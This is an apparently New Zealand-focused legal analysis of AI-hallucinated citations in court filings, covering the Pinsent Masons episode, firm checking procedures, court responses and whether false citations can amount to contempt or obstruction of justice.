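Much more is known about how Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, went wrong, because it gave the court 59 pages of a junior solicitor's exchanges with an AI program it was piloting. Mullen (2026) set out the exchanges in the 22 May judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, which does not name the program.

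The case was a routine, unopposed application to replace an insolvency practitioner who was changing firms. The draft order would have released the outgoing liquidator from liability, and the judge asked what power the court had to do that. The junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to the program. One of its early suggestions was rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A asked about rule 12.37 instead, and the program generated a reply that called this rule better and described a power in rule 12.37(5) that does not exist.

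When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the program produced a complete and convincing subparagraph "based on my general legal knowledge". The response included a caveat that it was not fully confident of the wording and advice to verify it on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A does not appear to have done so, and sent the text to a senior associate, Samantha Poulton, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power and found none, but thought her colleague had now found it.

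On 30 March Lawyer A sent a draft letter to Poulton and to the supervising partner, Steven Cottee. Cottee accepted the quotation without looking up the rule and replied that the documents looked "good to go". Poulton didn't look up the rule either, and gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had checked it.

That afternoon, Lawyer A asked the program again what the rule said. The program repeated the false text with another warning and offered to search for the original, then reported that it could not retrieve it. It advised Lawyer A either to check the wording or to stop presenting it as a quotation. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the words "which provides as follows" in front of the text, and filed the letter at 2.51 pm.

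The judge looked up the rule, found that it was about something else, and asked for an explanation. Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the program, which correctly answered that the quoted wording appeared nowhere in it and advised a frank admission. Lawyer A then asked it for a different letter explaining why the firm had referred to the rule. This letter was also misleading, because it presented the invented text as a summary of several real provisions. Poulton approved it, believing that her colleague had done some real research, and did not refer it to Cottee.

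Mullen had no statement from Lawyer A and made no final findings of fact. He accepted that the two supervisors had not known about the AI and had not meant to mislead him. But all three lawyers missed a very simple check. Anyone could have read rule 12.37(5) for free in a few minutes.

Pinsent Masons also had a policy, which warned staff that AI could produce believable but fabricated material, made them responsible for fact-checking it, and required an appropriately qualified person to check client work. Even so, Poulton said she had been unaware of AI hallucinations at the time. The program gave better warnings than many chatbots do, but only one person saw them, and that person ignored them.

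### A procedure that leaves evidence

New Zealand lawyers already have duties of competence and supervision under their conduct rules. The failures at these two firms suggest how a firm might get its people to carry out those duties even when a filing is due.

**Permitted tools.** The firm should list the tools its lawyers may use and what each is for. It might allow Harvey, with the New Zealand source selected, for finding cases, and a general assistant only for tidying prose. The list should also cover AI summaries in search engines. A complete ban is not much protection. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes an Alberta case, *Reddy v Saroya*, in which a contractor drafted a court document with hallucinated citations. The lawyer had banned AI tools in his firm, but the Court of Appeal still held him ultimately responsible.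 Any rule about AI should therefore also bind contractors, and the firm should check their citations as it checks its own.

**Client confidentiality.** Client documents should go only into tools whose contracts specify where the vendor stores the data, how long the vendor keeps it, who can read it and whether anyone may use it for training. Clayton Utz, an Australian firm, uses a version of Harvey that stores and processes everything in Australia. Bell Gully's announcement mentions secure storage but not its location. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reports that Britain's Upper Tribunal has warned that uploading confidential material to a public tool such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. That ruling doesn't bind New Zealand courts, but they could reach the same conclusion. Even inside a secure platform, a firm should restrict each client's documents to the people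 working on the matter.

A lawyer who passes on research should say which parts came from AI and whether anyone has checked them. Mullen thought Lawyer A's supervisors should have made both expectations clear. A line at the top of the email would be enough. If Poulton had read "from the AI, not yet checked" above the supposed rule, she would probably have opened the rule. A supervisor should check the authorities either way, because the people most likely to skip the check are also likely to leave out the line.

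**Named sign-off.** One named person, preferably not the one who did the research, should open every authority in the final version and sign a list. Approving the argument is a separate job. At Pinsent Masons two experienced lawyers approved a letter, and each could suppose that somebody else had dealt with the law. A sign-off list can be very plain. The entries below are made up, apart from the two citations, which come from *Jones* and *Chen*:

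| Authority | Cited for | Opened in | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte* [2012] NZCA 226 | Oppressive lending (para 14) | Judicial Decisions Online | Senior associate, 3 March | Real case about an accountant's fee; removed |
| *Teddy v Police* [2015] NZSC 62 | Procedure (para 19) | Supreme Court website | Senior associate, 3 March | Number belongs to another case; removed |

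The firm should not send or file the document until every row has a result, and any authority added later needs a new row. Urgent filings should get no exemption, because people are most tempted to trust a neat draft when they are rushed. Sullivan & Cromwell's errors were in an emergency motion.

**Supervision and training.** Everyone who approves documents needs the training, including partners who never use the tools. Training can't replace the sign-off, as Sullivan & Cromwell found. In *AI and the legal profession*, Maasland, a partner at MinterEllisonRuddWatts, recalls using AI tools to handle a complex, urgent transaction over a summer break, when a year earlier he would have called his team back from holiday. He worries that, in the longer term, junior lawyers will lose the routine work they used to learn from. In litigation that work includes looking up cases, so a firm that hands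 it all to software may also end up with fewer people who can tell when a case has been misread. Having juniors do the checking, with a senior lawyer testing a sample, would keep some of that training.

**Records.** The firm should keep the prompts, the answers, the sources selected and the signed list with the matter's other papers, under the same confidentiality. Pinsent Masons could tell the judge what had happened only because the program had stored the exchanges. If a court queries a citation, somebody outside the original team should read those records before anyone drafts a reply. Lawyer A made their own mistake worse by using the same program to write the explanation for it.

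### How much a check is worth

Simple arithmetic shows why the sign-off matters more than the choice of tool. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Harvey or any New Zealand firm.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the citations in a firm's drafts are false, and that each filing has 30 citations. If the errors are independent, the chance that a filing contains at least one false citation is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If a reviewer catches 95 per cent of the errors, the error rate per citation falls to 0.05 per cent, and the chance that a filing contains at least one falls to 1 − 0.9995³⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. Across 1,000 such filings, review would reduce the number with a false citation from about 260 to about 15.

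Other assumptions give the following shares of filings with at least one false citation:

| False citations in the draft | No check | Check catches 60% | Check catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 26% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 79% | 45% | 7% |

A firm with a mediocre tool (a 1 per cent error rate) and a careful reviewer (who catches 95 per cent of errors) does better than a firm with no reviewer and a tool that makes a fifth as many errors. It also does slightly better than a firm with the more accurate tool and a reviewer who catches only 60 per cent of errors. A firm with both the more accurate tool and the careful reviewer does best.

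In theory, two reviewers who each independently caught 95 per cent of errors would leave a false citation in fewer than one filing in 1,000. Pinsent Masons had two people review its letter, but they did not work independently. One relied on the other's approval, neither opened the source, and they caught none of the letter's errors.

A firm can test its reviewers by planting a few false citations in practice drafts and counting how many they find, much as Liu and colleagues did with AI checkers. Some should be real cases that don't support the point, because a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss those.

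## What happens when a false citation is found

In New Zealand, a person who files a false citation usually gets a reminder of the GenAI guidelines and no penalty. The harshest known response to the citations themselves is a larger costs award, made in *O'Driscoll v Rehab Co Mobile* against a litigant who kept citing non-existent cases after the guidelines came up. No New Zealand lawyer is known to have faced a sanction for a false citation. Abroad, lawyers have had to pay the other side's expenses, and an Australian solicitor lost the right to run his own practice.

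### What the opponent should do

The opposing party is often the first to notice a false citation. Kea's lawyers raised the problem in *Wikeley*, and in *Pasuengos* the Australian immigration minister's side identified the false authorities before the final hearing.

An opponent who can't find a case should rule out innocent explanations, such as a mistyped year, before writing to anyone. Keeping a record of where they looked and how long it took will strengthen a later request for costs.

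The opponent should next write to the filer, naming each doubtful authority, identifying the paragraph that relies on it, and asking for a copy of the judgment by a set date. Asking for a copy works better than accusing the filer of using AI, because a filer who has a real judgment can send it, and the opponent rarely knows how the error came about.

In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University*, an English case in the New Zealand Law Society's digest, the university's solicitors asked for copies of the authorities cited in an application. The claimant's solicitor did not reply, but filed a new application and asked the court to disregard the first. The court ordered his firm to pay wasted costs, which lawyers, rather than their clients, pay when their conduct causes another party needless expense.

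The opponent should then tell the court, even if the filer has agreed to withdraw the citation, because the judge may already have read it. A one-page memorandum with the correspondence attached is enough. If the hearing is a day or two away, the opponent should write to the filer and the court at the same time.

Even when a citation is false, the opponent still has to answer the argument. In a United States Tax Court case on Charlotin's list, a memorandum prepared by a paralegal had bad citations but stated the law accurately. An opponent who showed only that the cases were false could still lose on the legal point.

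### Withdrawing, correcting and explaining

A filer who receives such a letter should look up the authority straight away. If it is real, they can send a copy and correct any mistake in the reference. If it isn't, they should withdraw it and every sentence that depends on it, then check all the other authorities in the document, because a tool that produced one false case may well have produced others. They should then give the court and the other side a corrected version with the changes marked.

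The explanation can be short. A litigant without a lawyer might write:

> Paragraph 12 of my submissions of 3 March cites a case that I cannot find. I got it from a chatbot and did not check it. I withdraw the case and the two sentences that rely on it. I have now looked up every other case in the document. I attach a corrected copy. I am sorry for the trouble this has caused.

Every sentence in the letter has to be true, especially the one about the other cases. If another false case turned up later, the filer would find it very hard to excuse.

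Mr Wikeley's experience suggests that a court will still consider the arguments of someone who promptly corrects false citations. He withdrew a memorandum dated 10 September 2024 that cited false cases, and the New Zealand Court of Appeal (2024) took into account another dated two days later. The second memorandum did not persuade the judges, who still thought that letters he and his sons had sent to a company's interim liquidators breached court orders.

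Playing the problem down is a mistake. In *Ayinde*, the council pointed out that five cases were fake, and the law centre on the other side replied that they were "cosmetic errors" that could be easily explained but did not need to be, the Law Gazette reported. The judge called the letter "remarkable". The court ordered wasted costs and referred both the barrister and the law centre's solicitor to regulators, the solicitor because he had not done enough once he knew about the problem.

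A lawyer who ignores a court's questions about a false citation can also be referred for investigation. Neilson (2026), in *Disciplinary referral for lawyer caught using AI*, reported that a Queensland solicitor had ignored a senior judge's requests to explain a fake citation. Justice Kristen Walker of the Supreme Court of Victoria referred her for investigation.

### What the judge can do

A judge can disregard the false authority and decide the case on the real ones. Many judges also comment on it in the published judgment, as the Supreme Court did in *Jones* and *Chen*. A judge can also increase a costs award, refuse something the filer has asked for, or refer a lawyer to the Law Society. In fairness, the judge should ask for an explanation before taking any of these more serious steps, because a wrong reference may be a typing error.

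Courts abroad have responded in other ways that penalise the filer very little. In cases that Charlotin lists, a federal court in Texas told a self-represented plaintiff to refile without the fake citations, and one in Hawaii ordered further submissions with a declaration. A New South Wales court ordered a plaintiff to exclude all AI-generated material. These orders require the filer to fix the document. No New Zealand court is known to have made such orders, though they would suit many New Zealand cases.

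Three more decisions bring the number of known New Zealand cases to at least eight. According to NZ Skeptics, the Employment Court found in *Cunningham v healthAlliance* that two cases cited on procedural points did not exist. *QTR v BXD* is a decision of the Employment Relations Authority, the tribunal that decides most employment disputes before they can reach that court. In *RAP Holdings v Vero*, a company director asked the High Court to let him represent it. The table leaves out *Jones* and *Chen*.

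| Decision | Date | Filer | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wikeley v Kea Investments* [2024] NZCA 609 | 21 November 2024 | Appellant without a lawyer | Apparently non-existent cases in a memorandum; did not disclose AI use at first | Withdrew the memorandum; court noted the guidelines; no penalty |
| *LMN v STC (No 2)* [2025] NZEmpC 46 | 17 March 2025 | Plaintiff without a lawyer | One non-existent case | Reminder to check; main request granted |
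| *Cunningham v healthAlliance* | 29 August 2025 | Litigant without a lawyer | Two non-existent cases | Warning |
| *QTR v BXD* [2025] NZERA 716 | 2025 | Dismissed employee | False cases in a document for the employer's investigation; confidential material put into an AI program | Reminder of the guidelines; order against further uploads |
| *O'Driscoll v Rehab Co Mobile* [2026] NZERA 106 | 2026 | Applicant without a lawyer | Went on citing non-existent cases after the guidelines came up | Increased costs, partly for this reason |
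| *RAP Holdings v Vero* [2026] NZHC 1819 | 2026 | Company director | One apparently hallucinated case | Refused permission to represent the company, largely for other reasons |

In the New Zealand Employment Court's *LMN v STC* (2025), a plaintiff suing a small rural school missed the deadline to pay $12,000 as security for costs, money held in case she lost and had to contribute to the school's legal expenses. She asked to pay in instalments. The judge pointed out in one paragraph that a case she had cited did not exist, reminded her to check AI output, and gave her until 12 June to pay. The judge also ordered her to pay the school $500 because she had needed the court's indulgence after missing the deadline and had failed in a second application, not because of the false citation.

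In *QTR v BXD*, the Authority responded to the employee's false citations only with a reminder to take care with AI in tribunal and court proceedings. The employee had used the false cases in a document for the employer's disciplinary investigation, according to Business Canterbury, an employers' organisation. Duncan Cotterill's *AI use in Disciplinary Processes* explains that the employee had also uploaded the employer's internal documents and colleagues' personal details to an AI program, in breach of the employment agreement. The Authority ordered the employee not to upload such material again, and the employer can seek a penalty if the employee disobeys.

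That leaves *O'Driscoll* as the only one of the six in which false citations clearly cost the filer money. They were only part of the reason for the increase, and it is unclear how much of it they accounted for. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reported that the Authority was dealing with cases that "could not be found" as well as ones that did not exist, so a litigant who cites a real but obscure judgment should attach a copy.

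Anyone who cites *Wikeley* on this subject should also mention that the New Zealand Supreme Court (2025) allowed an appeal from the decision in November 2025. The decision's footnote about the other side's use of AI is probably as useful as before, because Kea brought the appeal and had no reason to complain about it.

### How much AI mattered in RAP Holdings

A company normally needs a lawyer to appear for it in the High Court. A director who wants to represent the company personally must ask for permission through a Mannix application. RAP Holdings was suing the insurer Vero over earthquake damage to a Christchurch property. Its only director and shareholder used AI to draft his Mannix application, which cited a case that appeared to be a hallucination. When Vero's lawyer raised this, the director did not dispute using AI, and he apologised.

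NZ Lawyer's *High Court prevents director who used AI to draft filing from representing his company* describes several reasons for the decision other than the use of AI, though its headline could suggest that he lost because of it. The claim was legally complicated, and had become harder to follow since the director amended it to remove any mention of the insurance rights the company had acquired from the former owners. The parties also disagreed about the foundations and how to repair them. The property was the director's own home, which made it hard for him to be objective, and he thought the dispute was mostly about facts when the main issues were legal.

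Because the director had relied on AI to prepare a fairly simple application, the judge was not confident that he could deal with the difficult legal questions in the claim. That inference is sensible, and a false citation strengthens it, but the judge could have reached the same view from the director's description of the case. The director would probably have lost even with a perfect application. A false citation could matter more in a simpler dispute, with a director who was less closely involved.

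Anyone asking a court for permission to act for someone else can still learn from the decision that the application is a sample of the applicant's work.

### What makes the result worse

Whether someone repeats the mistake after a warning seems to matter most. The plaintiff in *LMN* cited one false case and got what she mainly wanted, while the applicant in *O'Driscoll* heard about the guidelines, carried on and had to pay more. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, and courts elsewhere do not always follow it. In a Wisconsin appeal on Charlotin's list, a credit union pointed out that the cases a self-represented woman had cited did not exist. She responded with eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious. The judges admonished her strongly but still considered her arguments as best they could.

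The cost to the other side can also affect what the court orders. The Missouri Court of Appeals once ordered an appellant whose brief contained numerous fabricated citations to pay US$10,000 in damages for a frivolous appeal. In a later unemployment benefits case, it gave a self-represented litigant only a warning, explaining that the opponent was a state agency that had not needed to pay outside lawyers. The judges added that litigants should not rely on their "continued magnanimity". In New Zealand, the judge in *LMN* reasoned similarly about ordinary costs, limiting the award to $500 because the school had filed only one page.

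The effect of candour is harder to assess. Mr Wikeley did not disclose his use of AI at first and received no penalty, while the director in *RAP Holdings* admitted using it and lost. Neither result depended much on candour, which probably matters more in serious cases, where a judge has to decide whether someone was careless or meant to mislead. An early admission also saves the other side from having to prove the error.

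Lawyers get much less leniency, even when they admit the mistake. Both solicitors in *Pasuengos* apologised and described how they would prevent another one, but the court still referred them to the professional regulator. According to the New Zealand Law Society's digest, in immigration cases in Britain a supervisor who fails to check a junior's work may be more culpable than the junior.

The best-known Australian example is *Re Dayal*. A solicitor from Victoria gave the judge in a family law case a list and summaries of authorities from an AI research feature in his firm's practice software. Neither he nor anyone else at the firm had checked them. He paid the other side's solicitors for the wasted hearing, according to *Lawyer caught using AI-generated false citations in court case penalised*. The judge accepted his apology and thought he was unlikely to do it again, but referred him to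 the Victorian Legal Services Board because the public had an interest in how lawyers used AI.

On 19 August 2025, almost a year after the judgment, the Board varied his practising certificate. Charlotin records that he could no longer practise as a principal or operate his own firm, and had to work under supervision for two years. The result was severe for a lawyer who had apologised, cooperated and paid. He had also used a product made for lawyers, so buying one is not much of a defence.

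A New Zealand lawyer in the same position should expect a referral too, although no local decision confirms this. The New Zealand Law Society described the response so far as "an educative approach" and thought decision-makers might move towards enforcement, as they have overseas. *O'Driscoll* may be an early sign of that, but the person who filed in that case had no lawyer. The first New Zealand lawyer caught will probably find it hard to plead ignorance after so many published warnings.

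### Should people without lawyers get more leniency?

The argument for leniency is that many people represent themselves because they can't afford a lawyer, and a chatbot may be the only help they have. Lou and Shin suspect that muddled lay prompts cause more model errors, and argue that the people who write them are also the least able to notice those errors. These people may also trust a chatbot more when it agrees with what they already believed about the law. If a mistake could lead to a large bill, some people with good claims might not file at all.

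When New Zealand's judiciary issued the guidelines, it accepted that AI could improve access to justice, and the defendant in *Ale v Easthope* had some success using it. An Australian court made a similar point about people without lawyers and those whose first language isn't English, while dismissing a claim by a Mr Ba, who had relied on AI-generated documents that nobody could produce or verify. The law firm Piper Alderman reported that the court found a "pattern of obstruction and prevarication" in his conduct.

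False citations can also burden the opposing party. The school in *LMN* told the court that its resources were dwindling because of the plaintiff's "incessant filing" in several places. According to the law firm Matheson, an Irish employment adjudicator told a claimant it was unfair to send the other side on "a wild-goose chase for cases that don't exist". In *Jones*, Ms Smith had no lawyer either, so leniency towards one person without a lawyer can leave another searching for cases that don't exist.

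Lawyers for employers say that AI has made disputes more expensive in general. Lane Neave's *Is AI quietly increasing legal fees in employment law matters?* describes complaints that allege discrimination, bullying and unjustified dismissal all at once, sometimes from people who still have their jobs. The employer's lawyer has to assess every allegation, however weak. The firm gives no figures and earns fees from such work, but its explanation is plausible. Dynamic Business reported that the president of Australia's Fair Work Commission has said the surge in claims is also reducing the commission's capacity for cases that affect many people, including those on the undervaluation of women's work.

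This is better evidence of a problem with AI-written claims than with false citations. A long, weak complaint can take days to answer even if it cites no invented cases. Penalties for false citations would do little about such complaints.

*Khan v Aldi* has the same limitation. According to CCIWA, a Western Australian business group, Mr Khan started work at the supermarket on 29 September 2025 and lost his job on 26 March 2026, three days short of the six months he needed to claim unfair dismissal. He filed an AI-generated application that evening and continued despite the Commission's warnings, but at the hearing he conceded that he was not eligible and dropped the claim.

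On 19 August 2026 the Commission ordered Mr Khan to pay A$1,230 towards Aldi's costs. HRD's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* noted that this was unusual because each side there normally pays its own costs. Deputy President Easton decided that it had been unreasonable to continue the claim without critically assessing the AI material against the Commission's guidance. He wrote that the order "will deter Mr Khan, and hopefully other applicants in the same position", according to Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026). Mr Khan's mistake was about a date, not a false citation, but the same reasoning would apply to a litigant who ignored warnings about invented cases.

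Some lawyers want more of these orders. The law firm Ashurst argues that employers can and should seek costs to discourage hopeless AI-written claims. Byrnes, a lawyer quoted by HR Leader, thinks there must be consequences for people who break the Commission's new rules on AI. In April 2025, after *Wikeley* had ended without a penalty, RNZ reported that the legal scholar Matt Bartlett was calling New Zealand's guidelines "laissez-faire".

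Neither side can prove its main claim, because there seems to be no study of whether costs orders frighten off people with good cases or reduce false citations. The orders probably do little to deter first-time filers from citing false cases, because a person who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases has no reason to think the penalty applies to them. They should have more effect on people who have already been warned.

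Keeping compensation separate from punishment would help. Suppose an opponent's lawyer charges $400 an hour and spends two hours looking for invented cases. The opponent is $800 worse off, whether the filer was dishonest or simply trusted the citations. Asking the filer to pay some or all of that is fair even the first time, if the opponent can show the work. The amount is small enough that it should not keep many people out of court. In *Ndaryiyumvire*, the English court described a wasted costs order against a law firm as compensatory, not penal. Anything more should usually wait until the filer has ignored a clear warning, as the applicant did in *O'Driscoll*.

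Judges should also penalise the false citation, not the admission that AI produced it. Byrnes said that some applicants in the Fair Work Commission flatly deny using AI when they obviously have. If admitting AI use increases what people have to pay, more of them will deny it, and the other side will have to spend even more time proving what went wrong.

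## When a false citation becomes contempt or obstruction of justice

In New Zealand, a person who honestly believed that a false citation was real has probably not committed contempt or obstructed justice, however careless they were. The real risk is to people who knew the citation was false, or did not honestly believe it was real, and still wanted the judge to accept it. No New Zealand court is known to have ruled on this, so this conclusion depends mainly on the sources behind the Supreme Court's warning.

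In a footnote in *Jones*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand cited six paragraphs of the English judgment in *Ayinde*, two sections of New Zealand's *Crimes Act 1961* and two subsections of its *Contempt of Court Act 2019*, without quoting or explaining any of them. The table also includes the parts of the 2019 Act on disrupting a hearing and disobeying an order.

| Provision | Conduct | Maximum for an individual |
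|---|---|---|
| Contempt of Court Act, ss 10 and 11 | Wilfully disrupting proceedings, or wilfully disobeying a direction during a hearing | 3 months in prison, a $10,000 fine or 200 hours of community work |
| Contempt of Court Act, s 16 | Knowingly failing to comply with a court order | 6 months in prison, a $25,000 fine or 200 hours of community work |
| Contempt of Court Act, ss 26 and 27 | Any other contempt that judges still recognise | 6 months in prison |
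| Crimes Act, s 116 | Conspiring to obstruct or defeat the course of justice | 7 years in prison |
| Crimes Act, s 117(e) | Wilfully attempting to obstruct or defeat it | 7 years in prison |

### The power Parliament left to judges

Contempt law used to be scattered across old judgments and several statutes. In *Reforming the Law of Contempt of Court* (2017), New Zealand's Law Commission objected that people could not easily find out what the law was. They could also go to prison for contempt without a charge under any statute, or without a trial.

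In the 2019 Act, Parliament abolished six kinds of contempt that judges had developed, including disobeying court orders and misconduct in front of a judge (contempt "in the face of the court"). It replaced them with specific wrongs, such as disrupting a hearing, knowingly breaching an order, or researching a case while on its jury.

Filing a false citation is not one of these wrongs. Section 10, on disruption, is a poor fit because it lets a judge exclude the person from the courtroom or have them held until the court rises for the day. Those powers make sense against someone shouting at a witness, but not against someone who emailed submissions a week earlier.

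Section 22, a less obvious candidate, makes it an offence to publish certain false statements about a judge or court that create a real risk of undermining public confidence in the judiciary's independence, integrity, impartiality or authority. Parliament defined "publish" so widely that sending a document to one person counts. Ms Chen arguably made a false statement about the Supreme Court when she attributed a ruling in "Vélez v Ticketmaster" to it, but an invented ruling on contract law is unlikely to create that risk. The Law Commission was concerned about "false and egregious attacks" on judges. The judges in *Jones* did not mention section 22.

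The remaining provision is section 26(2), which preserves the courts' authority to punish contempt "in any circumstances to which this Act does not apply". The Law Commission had recommended that the High Court keep a residual power over such conduct, and Parliament agreed. The preserved authority includes the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, the powers it holds as a superior court without a statute granting them. Under section 26(4), the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court have the same authority over these contempts.

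Section 26(3) extends the High Court's protection to courts and tribunals that cannot punish a contempt themselves. The Employment Relations Authority, for example, has powers over disruption and disobedience under the Act, but apparently no general power over other contempts. If someone deliberately filed an invented case there, a contempt proceeding would probably have to go to the High Court.

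The preserved power does not cover the specific wrongs, because section 26(1) removes a court's inherent power to punish any conduct that the Act already allows it to punish. The judges in *Jones* cited section 26(2) and (4), so they evidently assumed that a false citation falls outside the specific wrongs.

Section 26 preserves the power but doesn't define contempt. Filers still have to read the judgments to find out what conduct or knowledge contempt requires, which is what the Law Commission complained about in 2017.

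Section 27 caps the High Court's penalty for these contempts at six months' imprisonment and allows an appeal. The cap is written only for the High Court, but the Supreme Court has "the same authority", so the same limit presumably applies. A filer punished by the Supreme Court would have no higher court to appeal to, which is a good reason for the Supreme Court to leave such a case to the High Court.

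### The crimes in the footnote

New Zealand has no offence called "obstruction of justice". The judges in *Jones* evidently meant the two sections of the Crimes Act that they cited.

Section 116 applies to anyone who "conspires to obstruct, prevent, pervert, or defeat the course of justice". A conspiracy needs an agreement, so a solicitor and client could be guilty if they agreed to file a submission citing a case they both knew was fake. Two lawyers who each assumed the other had checked the citation have not agreed to mislead anyone.

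Section 117(e) can apply to a person acting alone. It covers anyone who "wilfully attempts in any other way" to obstruct or defeat the course of justice. The heading of section 117 is "Corrupting juries and witnesses", and its first four paragraphs are about threats, bribes and other corrupt means. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that paragraph (e) is limited to similarly corrupt conduct. The words "in any other way" would give the prosecutor a good answer.

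*Justice's Course*, an old newspaper report in Papers Past, describes a more typical use of an earlier version of the offence. A jury found William Bobbett guilty of writing to a prosecution witness to persuade her to give false evidence. A litigant who trusts a chatbot does not intend to mislead the court as Bobbett did, even if the judge ends up with false information.

Parliament did not define "wilfully" in section 117. In ordinary use it means on purpose, and "attempts" suggests the same, since a person cannot attempt to mislead a court by accident. The neighbouring offences support this reading. Perjury requires a witness to know that a statement is false and to intend to mislead, and fabricating evidence requires an intent to mislead. When Parliament made people criminally responsible for carelessness in certain duties to protect life, it said so and required a "major departure" from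 the care expected of a reasonable person.

It is less clear whether "wilfully" covers a person who realises that a case may be false and files it anyway. No known New Zealand decision has applied section 117(e) to a false citation.

A false explanation may be easier to prosecute than the false citation itself. A cited case is a legal authority, not evidence, so inventing one is unlikely to be "fabricating evidence". But a filer who knowingly swears a false affidavit that they read every judgment has probably committed perjury if they meant to mislead the court. Perjury also carries up to seven years in prison.

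### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

For contempt, the Supreme Court relied on the English High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two judges dealt with a pair of cases. In one, Mr Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in training when she wrote the grounds of his claim, which cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, "El Gendi", carried the neutral citation of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had a duty to house him during the review, although the statute provided only that it "may" do so.

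In February 2025 Haringey's solicitor told the law centre instructing the barrister that he could not find the cases she had cited. The law centre repeatedly asked her for copies. She never sent any, but she drafted the reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She later told Justice Ritchie that she had dragged one of the cases, "El Gendi", into the document from a list she kept. He rejected her explanation, found that she had included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", and ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

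In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. The fake authorities cited to Justice Dias included a judgment attributed to the same judge.

In paragraphs 23 to 30, the High Court of Justice described how a court can respond to a lawyer who files false citations. It can criticise the lawyer publicly, make a costs or wasted costs order, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or refer the papers to the police. The choice depends partly on whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, and on how much time and money other people lost. The judges added that public criticism alone would rarely be enough.

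They reserved referral to the police for the worst cases, in which someone deliberately puts false material before a court to interfere with justice. In England that is a common law crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. They knew of one barrister jailed for 12 months for this crime, after deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court, though that case did not involve AI.

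Under the test for contempt in paragraph 26, the person must intend the court to treat the false material as genuine, and must either know that it is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. "Mere negligence" about whether it is false is not enough. If a contempt may have occurred, the court decides separately whether to start proceedings.

Ms Forey's conduct met the first stage. She denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said that she might have used AI-written summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and then untruthfully denied it in a witness statement. Either would be a contempt. In the second case, the contempt they identified was the false denial, not her failure to check the AI's output.

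The judges still decided against contempt proceedings. Some of the facts were too disputed for a summary process, and the people who had trained and supervised the lawyer might also have been at fault. She was very junior, and she already faced a regulator's investigation after public criticism. The judges also said they mainly wanted to make the consequences clear to other lawyers. They referred her to the regulator themselves and warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

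Mr Hussain's case did not reach the first stage. The judges called his failure to check "lamentable" but were satisfied that he had not realised the cases were fake. They reasoned that any attempt to deceive Justice Dias by citing a judgment she had never given was bound to fail. He had already reported himself to the solicitors' regulator, and the judges referred him too. They also accepted that Mr Al-Haroun had not meant to mislead anyone.

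### Is carelessness enough?

The New Zealand warning can easily give the impression that a false citation can be contempt even when it is an honest mistake. The judges wrote that relying on "unverified outputs" may be contempt in serious cases, and an output is unverified if nobody has checked it, whatever the filer believed.

Some arguments support reading the warning that way. The judges said nothing about knowledge, and an English decision does not bind them. Parliament has not always required knowledge either. A judge may fine a juror who intentionally researches information that the juror "ought reasonably to have known" was relevant to the trial. A test based on honest belief is also hard to enforce, because almost any filer can say they trusted the chatbot.

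The opposite reading, that negligence is not enough, is more convincing. "Unverified" describes the citation, and the words "in serious cases" leave room for a requirement about the filer's state of mind. The judges supported their warning with a passage that expressly rules out mere negligence. If they had wanted to reject that limit, they would surely have said so. It would also have been odd to widen a power to imprison people through a remark that did not affect the result, in a case without lawyers.

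The 2019 Act mostly supports this reading too, since section 10 applies to wilful conduct and section 16 to knowing disobedience. A careless juror faces only a fine of up to $5,000, and only if the research was intentional. The Law Commission's concern about fair notice would also be much more serious if judges could imprison someone for an honest mistake under an unwritten rule.

Even if New Zealand adopts the English test, the phrase "lack of an honest belief" will be hard to apply in some intermediate cases. Someone who cites a case they suspect is fake probably lacks an honest belief in it, but someone who pastes in 30 citations without reading them may have no belief about any of them. Taken literally, the test would catch the second person too, but the English judges did not apply it so strictly to Mr Hussain.

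A lawyer who knows an AI model's error rate could honestly believe that each citation in a document is probably right without honestly believing that they all are. In the Princeton test, GPT-5.1 got about 6.6 per cent of its American case citations wrong. At that rate, if the errors were independent, the chance that all the citations in a document with 30 of them were right would be only about 13 per cent (0.9343³⁰ ≈ 0.13). No court seems to have considered this problem, and a judge would probably ask about each citation separately, because each is a separate claim that a case exists.

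The standard of proof is a further obstacle. The 2019 Act requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for disruption and for breach of an order. It sets no standard for the preserved contempts, but a New Zealand judge would very likely require the same one before sending someone to prison.

In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, an English case summarised in *Ayinde*, people without a lawyer relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal case and said the summary came from their "extensive legal network". The judge "somewhat reluctantly" decided against contempt proceedings. He thought it unlikely that any judge could be sure they had known the summary was fake, and nobody could compel them to say who had supplied it.

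Chatbot records could make dishonesty easier to prove. If a chatbot replied that it could not find a case, and the user cited that case in a filing an hour later, the user's claim to have honestly believed the case was real is much less credible.

### Contempt in New Mexico

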